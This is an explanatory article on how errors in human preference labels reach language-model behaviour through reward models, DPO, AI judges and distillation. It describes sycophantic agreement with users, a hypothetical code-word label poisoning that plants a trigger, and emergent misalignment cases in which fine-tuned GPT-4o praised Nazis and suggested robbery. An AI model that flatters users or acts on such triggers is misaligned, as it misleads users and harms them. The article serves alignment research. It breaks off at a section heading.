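# How learned models between human labels and final behaviour reduce or magnify errors in the labels

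## How human labels reach a model's behaviour, and what goes wrong in them

A large language model learns most of what it can do by predicting text. Developers then train it further on human judgements so that it answers questions usefully and refuses requests it should. People supply these judgements by writing example answers, scoring responses, or marking the better of two responses. Each judgement is a label, and some labels are wrong because annotators, the people who supply them, get tired, misread instructions or share blind spots. Occasionally, someone falsifies labels on purpose.

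In most training pipelines, developers use human labels to train an intermediate model that scores responses, compares them or writes examples, and the final model learns from its output. The intermediate model might average out scattered mistakes, because it fits one rule to thousands of judgements. It might also turn a slight bias in the labels into a consistent rule, which further training then strengthens. The outcome depends on the kind of error and on how the labels reach the final model.

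### The routes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name the capital of Australia and adds that it must be Sydney. Response A corrects the user and says it is Canberra. Response B agrees with the user in a friendly, well-written paragraph. An annotator in a hurry marks B as better. The two responses and the label form a preference pair, in this case an incorrect one.

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. The base policy, π₀, is the model before the training stage under discussion.

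The shortest route is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write demonstrations, and training raises the probability of each demonstration word by word. OpenAI used imitation as the first step in training InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations for this step. Developers can also use preference labels this way if they keep the winner of each pair, discard the loser, and train the model to copy the winners, such as the paragraph about Sydney.

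Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts a reward model in between. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To train one on comparisons, developers need a formula that links numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

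Here r(x, A) is the score of response A, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Sydney label raises the score of B and lowers the score of A. But it acts on the same parameters as every other label, and in many of those the accurate answer hopefully won.

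The reinforcement learning stage needs no labels at all. The policy produces responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm moves the policy toward higher scores. It maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy:

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts x and the responses y that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the base policy and grows as the two diverge, and β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring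 answers.

The exact solution of this problem makes the role of β plain:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward divided by β, so 1/β measures the optimisation pressure. If the reward model scores B one point above A, the solution multiplies the odds of B against A by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training runs may not reach the exact solution, and developers differ considerably in how much optimisation pressure they apply. Anthropic, another AI company, set the weight of the penalty at only 0.001 for its 2022 assistant, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says the penalty might have been unnecessary.

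For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. With this method, the policy is trained only on the reward model's scores for responses that no person has judged, and never directly on the Sydney pair.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from the same objective and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round, so that it expresses the reward as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt, that extra term cancels. The Bradley–Terry formula can then act on the policy itself, and training minimises the average of

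−log σ(β · log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β · log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

where w is the winner of the pair and l the loser. The Sydney label now pushes B up and A down in the policy, relative to where the base policy had them. The update gives more weight to a pair the more the policy's implied reward disagrees with the label. A mislabelled pair therefore pulls hardest when the policy already ranks the two responses correctly, a property that the reward-model loss shares. On paper DPO and RLHF aim at the same optimum. Any difference in how they treat a bad label has to come from the distance between theory and practice: finite data, and the new responses that only the reinforcement learning stage brings in.

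AI feedback replaces the annotator with a second language model, the judge. People write a rubric, the judge labels the pairs, and developers use DPO or RLHF as before. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, holds more than a million pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations, according to *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. Human judgement still affects the labels through the rubric and the judge's own training. A judge that learned from many pairs like the Sydney one may favour the same kind of answer.

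In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the responses or probabilities of a finished model (the teacher). The student's developers may never handle a human label. If the teacher has learned to agree with users about Sydney, its outputs carry that behaviour into the student's training data.

### Random, systematic and deliberate errors

Random noise consists of label errors that are independent of what the responses contain. Some are misclicks, and others come from fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Over time, their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Two of the three produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on, which was also when agreement fell most steeply. The sample is small and the task was not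 preference labelling, but the habit would carry over easily. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response, while the software shuffles the positions, produces random noise. The flip rate, ε, is the share of preference labels that favour the wrong response.

Systematic errors favour responses with a recognisable feature. Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 that "lying isn't helpful", but they still often preferred responses with web addresses that led nowhere, even though such falsehoods are among the easiest to check. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists length and fluent confidence among the features commonly favoured. Agreement with the user is another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match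 the user's views. The error in the Australian example was systematic if the annotator marked B because it was pleasant and agreeable, and random if the mouse slipped, but the label is the same in both cases.

In deliberate corruption, someone alters labels or examples to make the model behave in a particular way. An annotator could mark the harmful response as better whenever the prompt contains a certain code word, and label everything else honestly.

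Whether a training route dampens or magnifies an error depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that, among pairs in which the user states a falsehood, 10% of the labels favour the response that goes along with it. A final model that goes along with falsehoods in 4% of such conversations has dampened the error relative to the labels, and one that does so in 30% has magnified it. If DPO on the same pairs would have produced a model that goes along in 2%, an RLHF model at 4% has dampened the error relative to the labels but magnified it relative to direct training. Only the comparison with direct training isolates the effect of the intermediate model, and experimenters make it less often than would be useful because it requires training twice.

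### How often labels are wrong

Nobody has a direct count of wrong labels, because that would require a set of correct ones, so researchers report how often people agree on labels instead. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the company's 2022 assistant. Anthropic had chosen these workers for the quality of their conversations and did not filter them on their labels. Annotators still disagree when they are carefully recruited. For *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of instruction following, four annotators judged every pair, all of them native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings. They agreed 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

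Estimating a flip rate from agreement requires an assumption. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement then corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%, and HH-RLHF's 63% to about 24%. If the researchers were instead always right, the 63% would mean that 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, infers a baseline noise of 10–15% from the 63%, which is lower than either calculation gives.

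The assumption may fail, because annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model predicts such disagreement. At a reward margin of 1.6, the better response wins 83% of the time, and two annotators who independently choose it with that probability will agree on about 72% of pairs. The InstructGPT figure is therefore as consistent with a dataset of error-free judgments between closely matched responses as with one in which one label in six is wrong.

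Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. Two annotators can give different overall verdicts because one puts safety first and the other helpfulness, even if both have done the job properly. Differences in values do not explain all disagreement, though, since people also disagree with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of irritating phrasing in research papers, two annotators labelled 80 items a second time without being warned, and kept 61 and 67 of their original labels. That task is a matter of taste, so annotators are probably more consistent on clearer questions.

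Agreement between annotators also doesn't prove that a label is right. If a dead link misleads all of them, they will agree on the wrong label. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a separate group of annotators who took no screening test and whose labels were not used for training. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened annotators did.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to distinguish labelling mistakes from close calls. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the reward margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average went against the recorded label, even though the models had trained on that label. In one close call, with an average margin of 0.0027, the assistant answered a request for a running plan with either "What kind of running are you interested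 in?" or a near-identical question about the kind of programme. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest margins in the label's favour, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the strongest margins against it. The last group looks like real error, while some pairs in the middle group have no right answer. The method can miss the annotators' systematic errors, because all ten models will learn them from the same labels and GPT-4 may share some of them.

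Wu tested annotators' reliability by secretly swapping their choices and checking whether they noticed, a technique from psychology known as choice blindness. Fifty paid participants each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91.0% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2–94.2%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

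The swap came after the click, so the 91% doesn't measure whether the click was right. The page also displayed only one response, while real annotation tools often display both. Participants remembered their choices better than one might infer from the 91%: of the 200 written reasons, 69 still fitted the response that the participant had really chosen and 42 fitted the substitute. (Most of the rest were too vague to assign.) The result is still evidence against relying on annotators to catch a reversed label when they explain their choices. A more relevant figure for the error rate is that the participants' own choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Wu also ran companion tests on AI judges and on reward models trained with swapped labels.

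### Faulty software and tired annotators

A label can be wrong even when the judgement behind it is sound. GPT-4 had written a critique of each response in the UltraFeedback dataset and given it an overall score. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, sorted the dataset by score and found that many responses with a score of 10 had harshly negative critiques. In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, dvsrepo (2023) traced the mismatch to a bug that systematically promoted the worst responses, so that those that had earned a score of 1 or less ended up with 10 or another high score. After a manual check of a few hundred responses, dvsrepo described most of those with a 10 as "totally useless".

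*Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Argilla's own account, puts the number of problematic examples at about 2,000. Wu writes that the correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but most of those changes came from a separate decision to stop using the overall score and rank responses by the average of GPT-4's ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that merging several ratings into one verdict is a choice between values wherever helpfulness and safety conflict. Most of the changes are therefore better described as a change of criterion than as a repair.

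Argilla then trained a model, Notus, by DPO on the new labels. Notus differed from an existing open model, Zephyr 7B beta, only in its preference data. On two chatbot benchmarks, Notus scored 91.42% (AlpacaEval) and 7.30 (MT-Bench), while Zephyr scored 90.60% and 7.34. The scores were close even though half the pairs had new winners, perhaps because the two responses in many of those pairs were similar in quality. The comparison cannot isolate the bug's effect, because Argilla changed the criterion at the same time.

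Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after long exposure to violent or distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer instant comfort and validation. Nobody has yet measured this effect in preference data. Let p be the usual probability that an annotator prefers the comforting response, f the share of labels given under strain, and δ the shift that strain causes. The dataset then records a preference of p + fδ. With p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the recorded preference is 53% instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this systematic error.

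The Bradley–Terry formula converts those three points into an extra reward margin of about 0.12 for the comforting response. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, that margin multiplies the response's odds by exp(0.12/β), which raises them by 13% at β = 1 and more than triples them at β = 0.1. Shared working conditions make the shift harder to spot. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

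All of these values are illustrative. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. Their hypothesis would be weaker if the labels stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the rubric. The most direct test would check whether annotators favour validating responses more as their cumulative exposure grows, but it needs records on individual annotators that outside researchers do not have.

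## What a learned model filters out of its labels and what it keeps

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, even when many of them are wrong, if the errors are of the right kind.

### Random flips

Suppose that careful annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that a fault then reverses each label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. A recorded label favours A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The recorded preference is therefore

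q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If A is preferred 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.2), then 68% of the recorded labels favour A (q = 0.68), which is still a majority. In general, q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so random flips move preferences toward 50% but don't reverse them as long as ε is below one half. When ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and when it is higher, the order reverses.

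However, the reward margin shrinks. A reward model that fits the recorded preferences exactly gives A a margin of log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 over B, whereas correct labels would have given log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective at β = 1, the smaller margin multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.1 instead of 4. The policy still shifts towards A, but by less, much as if developers had applied less optimisation pressure.

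Label noise shrinks large margins most. At ε = 0.2, no recorded preference can exceed 80%, so no margin can exceed 1.39. A 99% preference has a margin of 4.60 with clean labels and 1.35 with noisy ones, while the margin for a 55% preference falls from 0.20 to 0.12. A response that almost everyone would reject may therefore look only moderately worse than the alternative. The Bradley–Terry model also requires margins to add up across pairs, and the compressed margins no longer do, so a reward model can fit them only approximately.

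Noise also makes labels less informative. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped, detecting the preference in a closely matched pair with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2. Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so the model has to average across similar pairs. A large enough model can instead memorise individual labels, including flipped ones. Researchers can measure how much real reward models do this by flipping labels on purpose.

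The calculation fails when the flip rate depends on the response. Suppose that, in pairs where a user states a falsehood, such as the one about Sydney, careful annotators would prefer the correction 80% of the time. Hurried annotators flip half of those judgements to favour the agreeable response and make no mistakes in the other direction. The recorded preference for the correction is then 40% and its margin is −0.41, so the order has reversed, and collecting more labels would not restore it. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and every other label is right, the overall flip rate is only 4%, so a low average flip rate does not guarantee that a model will learn the right order everywhere.

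### Inherited and filtered error

A model can learn the habit of rewarding agreement only if it can represent agreement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) turns this idea into an exact formula for a simple kind of student, where "student" means a model that learns from a supervisor's labels. Let f be the function that gives the correct score for every input. The supervisor supplies f + e, where e is its error. The student can only form weighted sums of a fixed set of features, such as those computed by a frozen neural network. If it trains with squared loss on unlimited data, it learns the weighted sum closest to f + e, which is the projection of f + e onto the space of functions the student can form.

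The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part at right angles to it, e_out. The average squared errors are

supervisor: ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student: A + ‖e_in‖²

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because its features cannot fully express the truth. The student inherits all of e_in and filters out e_out, so it beats its supervisor exactly when ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. Richer features reduce A but also let the student represent more of the supervisor's mistakes.

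Li and Cai illustrate the formula with two sets of supervisors, with A equal to 2. Each set has one supervisor with a squared error of 8 and one with a squared error of 2, so the average is 5 in both. In the first set, the error of 8 lies wholly outside what the student can represent and the error of 2 lies wholly inside. Their students have errors of 2 and 4, an average of 3. In the second set, the error of 8 lies wholly inside and the error of 2 wholly outside, and the students have errors of 10 and 2, an average of 6. Comparing only the supervisors' accuracy would miss this difference.

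For a reward model, misclicks belong almost entirely to e_out because no feature of the responses predicts them. A preference for long answers belongs to e_in because almost any language model can represent length.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the effects of systematic and random label errors. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor saw only some of the features. A student trained on a supervisor's labels saw all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. It did, and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. In a further test,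 the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, which shows that it filtered out the added noise but kept the supervisor's own errors.

The disagreement between a student and its labels can therefore be a good sign. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the student's average squared error on the supervisor's labels the misfit, and prove that

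student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions available to the student form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The supervisor's function lies outside this region, the truth lies inside it, and the student's function is the point in the region nearest the supervisor's. The angle at the student's point is then at least a right angle, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth. If the student can represent the truth, A is zero in Li and Cai's formula, and the misfit is ‖e_out‖².

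Charikar and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. The improvement closely tracked the misfit. They also proposed choosing the supervisor whose error exceeds the misfit by the least. On one molecular dataset, this method picked the supervisor whose student had the lowest true error among the eight students. That student's error was 1.07, which is higher than the difference of 0.90, so the simple inequality did not hold exactly. A second theorem allows for this by adding terms for limited data and for truths that the student can only approximate.

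The theorem has a convexity condition, which holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network but not when they train all of it. It also covers only squared loss. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also relax the convexity condition by letting the student combine several models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

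Misfit cannot measure success when the student cannot represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a poor model learned from a good one, the misfit measured how much accuracy was lost. Li and Cai construct a case in which the same supervisor and student are compatible with two different truths. The misfit is 1 in both cases, but the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. Telling the two cases apart requires some correct labels or outside knowledge of the truth, however much unlabelled data is available.

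An inaccurate supervisor can teach a student model better than an accurate one. In a synthetic test with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between the supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. In a small example of theirs, the student halves every number it learns. If the right answer is 1, the student outputs 0.5 after training on correct labels, but 1 after training on a supervisor's wrong answer of 2. These results concern linear students and squared loss, and all the experiments are synthetic. It is unknown how often accuracy is a misleading guide for choosing real annotators or AI judges.

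### Weak supervisors and strong students

Large language models are not linear, and pretraining gives them a great deal of knowledge before they see any label. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues tested how far that knowledge corrects a poor supervisor's mistakes. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a larger model on those labels alone, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels to give a performance ceiling for comparison.

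The share of the possible improvement that the student achieves is called the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of it.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, on subjects including ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap in chess but more of it on language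 tasks.

The weakest results came from reward modelling, the setting closest to RLHF, where models learned to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of the reason may be that the ground-truth labels were themselves human preferences, with whatever systematic errors those contain. Some of the ceiling model's advantage could then come from predicting annotators' habits, which a weak supervisor cannot pass on if it has not learned them.

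The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer. To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

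No single method worked on every task. Training a chain of models of increasing size helped in chess but not in reward modelling. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without any preference labels, added 10–20 percentage points to the recovery.

Human errors may be harder to filter than those of a small model. Language models learn from human writing, so they can probably represent human misconceptions well, but they aren't pretrained to imitate a particular small model. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from around 80% to about 5% with it. A systematic human error that a reward model can predict from the response is much closer to this case than to random noise.

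The experiments may also overstate how well the students overcome errors in their labels, because their pretraining data probably contained similar questions with correct answers. An image-recognition test avoided this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students used features from networks trained without class labels. One student reached 64.2%, closing 41.5% of the gap between the supervisor and the 74.9% ceiling. In all of these tests, Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy. They did not optimise a policy against the reward models, so the results cannot show whether the remaining errors would grow under optimisation.

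### Early correction and later imitation

With unlimited data and enough training, a student flexible enough to fit every label would reproduce all its supervisor's mistakes, so the gains depend on stopping before it does. In the reward-modelling experiments with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping when that accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovery in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Finding the peak requires correct labels, which are assumed to be missing in this set-up.

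*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that early correction occurs in a small artificial problem. Each input contains noise and two signals that indicate its class. Some signals are easy, while others are hard because the same class can appear with the signal or its exact negative, so a linear model cannot use them. The supervisor is linear and does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can in principle classify every input correctly.

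The student can correct some of the supervisor's errors because some inputs contain one easy and one hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns from the labels what the hard signal means. The student can then classify inputs that have only hard signals, including those the supervisor mislabelled. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student correctly classifies every training example at some point early in training, including the mislabelled ones.

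Further training can undo this filtering of label errors. Once the student classifies most examples correctly, the correctly labelled ones produce almost no loss, and the mislabelled ones dominate the updates. Wrong preference labels also come to dominate the updates in DPO and reward-model training. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student came close to perfect accuracy and then fell back to about the supervisor's level. Oh and colleagues observed this decline in experiments but have not proved that it must happen.

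Stopping early was not always necessary. With 2,000 examples, the student beat its supervisor even after training until it fitted every label, but with 75 examples it did not. A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by up to four points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives separate theoretical support for limiting training. Its bounds on the student's accuracy also depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy.

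### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Developers can also try to remove bad labels before the student learns them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct. Its input is the weak model's internal state at the end of the answer, which can hold signs of an error that the wording does not reveal. The network learns from a dataset with known answers. It then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

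The table below gives accuracy in per cent. Within each row, all the trained students used the same number of examples. "Unfiltered" means the examples were chosen without a trust score.

| Task and student | Weak supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
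| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering helped in every case, with a large benefit for OLMo2 on general knowledge and a small one in mathematics, where unfiltered labels had already produced most of the gain. On chess, OLMo2 stayed far below the result with correct labels, while Qwen3 exceeded it.

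Most of the advantage in that last result came from which puzzles the filter kept, rather than from their labels. About 95% of the chess moves that passed the filter matched the answer key. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the rest with the official answers, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels on an ordinary selection of puzzles. Some of the moves that didn't match the key were also good alternatives, according to a chess engine.

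The trust network needs its own labelled data. It worked on new datasets in the same format, such as a different set of multiple-choice questions, but became less reliable when the task changed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also did not test it on noisy human labels, where there is no internal state to inspect for errors.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is high, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, this method recovered 65% of the gap on SciQ, compared with 46% for ordinary training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it recovered 15%, compared with 4%.

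The BoolQ results also show that the confidence term from the earlier OpenAI experiments does not always help. With that term, the student scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%. Giving more weight to a model's own predictions helps only where those predictions are better than the labels. When Lang and colleagues used a stronger supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the term helped on BoolQ and recovered a third of the gap.

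### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A student can become more accurate than its labels only through averaging or prior knowledge. Averaging works when errors are scattered and the student has to fit many examples with one rule. Prior knowledge can come from pretraining, from a network design that makes the true pattern easier to learn than the mistakes, or from correct labels on another task, as with the trust network. A few clean labels on the task itself can serve the same purpose.

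Averaging cannot correct an error that most labels share on a recognisable type of response. The model's prior knowledge might, but only if training relies on it more than on the labels. A pretrained reward model may well have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it has also learned from human text what an agreeable answer looks like. If the labels reward agreement, training will make the model use its knowledge of agreeable answers.

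A policy trained directly on preference pairs also averages over many labels and starts with knowledge from pretraining, so a reward model can be more accurate than its labels and still give the policy no protection that direct training would have lacked. To add protection, the reward model has to average more effectively, or contribute knowledge that the policy does not have or that direct training would fail to use. If both start from the same base model and train on the same labels, the reward model has no additional knowledge to contribute.

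## Training directly on corrupted labels

Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning against a fixed answer key all train the policy without a learned reward, so they are the baseline for judging an intermediate model.

### Wrong demonstrations

For a demonstration made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, imitation minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This loss applies the same formula to correct and wrong demonstrations. Its gradient raises the network's raw score for the demonstrated word in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the word's current probability. If the policy names Canberra as the capital of Australia with probability 0.95 and Sydney with probability 0.03, the factor is 0.05 for a correct demonstration of Canberra and 0.97 for a wrong demonstration of Sydney.

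The pushes balance when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 10% of the demonstrations for this question say Sydney, a fully trained policy will say Sydney 10% of the time, so imitation neither reduces nor magnifies the labels' error rate. If the chatbot always gives its most probable answer, it won't make the error as long as wrong demonstrations stay in the minority for that kind of question.

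### Narrow errors with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that bad demonstrations can also change behaviour on unrelated prompts, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear with two control datasets, one containing secure code and one in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

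In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, although a reviewer would be more likely to miss them. None of the car-maintenance answers had recommended robbery, so training on them magnified the errors in the labels.

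To find out why, the OpenAI team compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that bringing out a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more probable.

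Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful responses after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Distance had no such effect when they instructed a model to play an evil character. The two accounts may still be partly compatible, because fine-tuning could bring out a malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

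The effect also occurs without demonstrations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an AI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Although o3-mini received only a score for each response, it became broadly misaligned in many of the fields tested. An intermediate model gives no protection if its scores reproduce the error.

### The share of bad demonstrations

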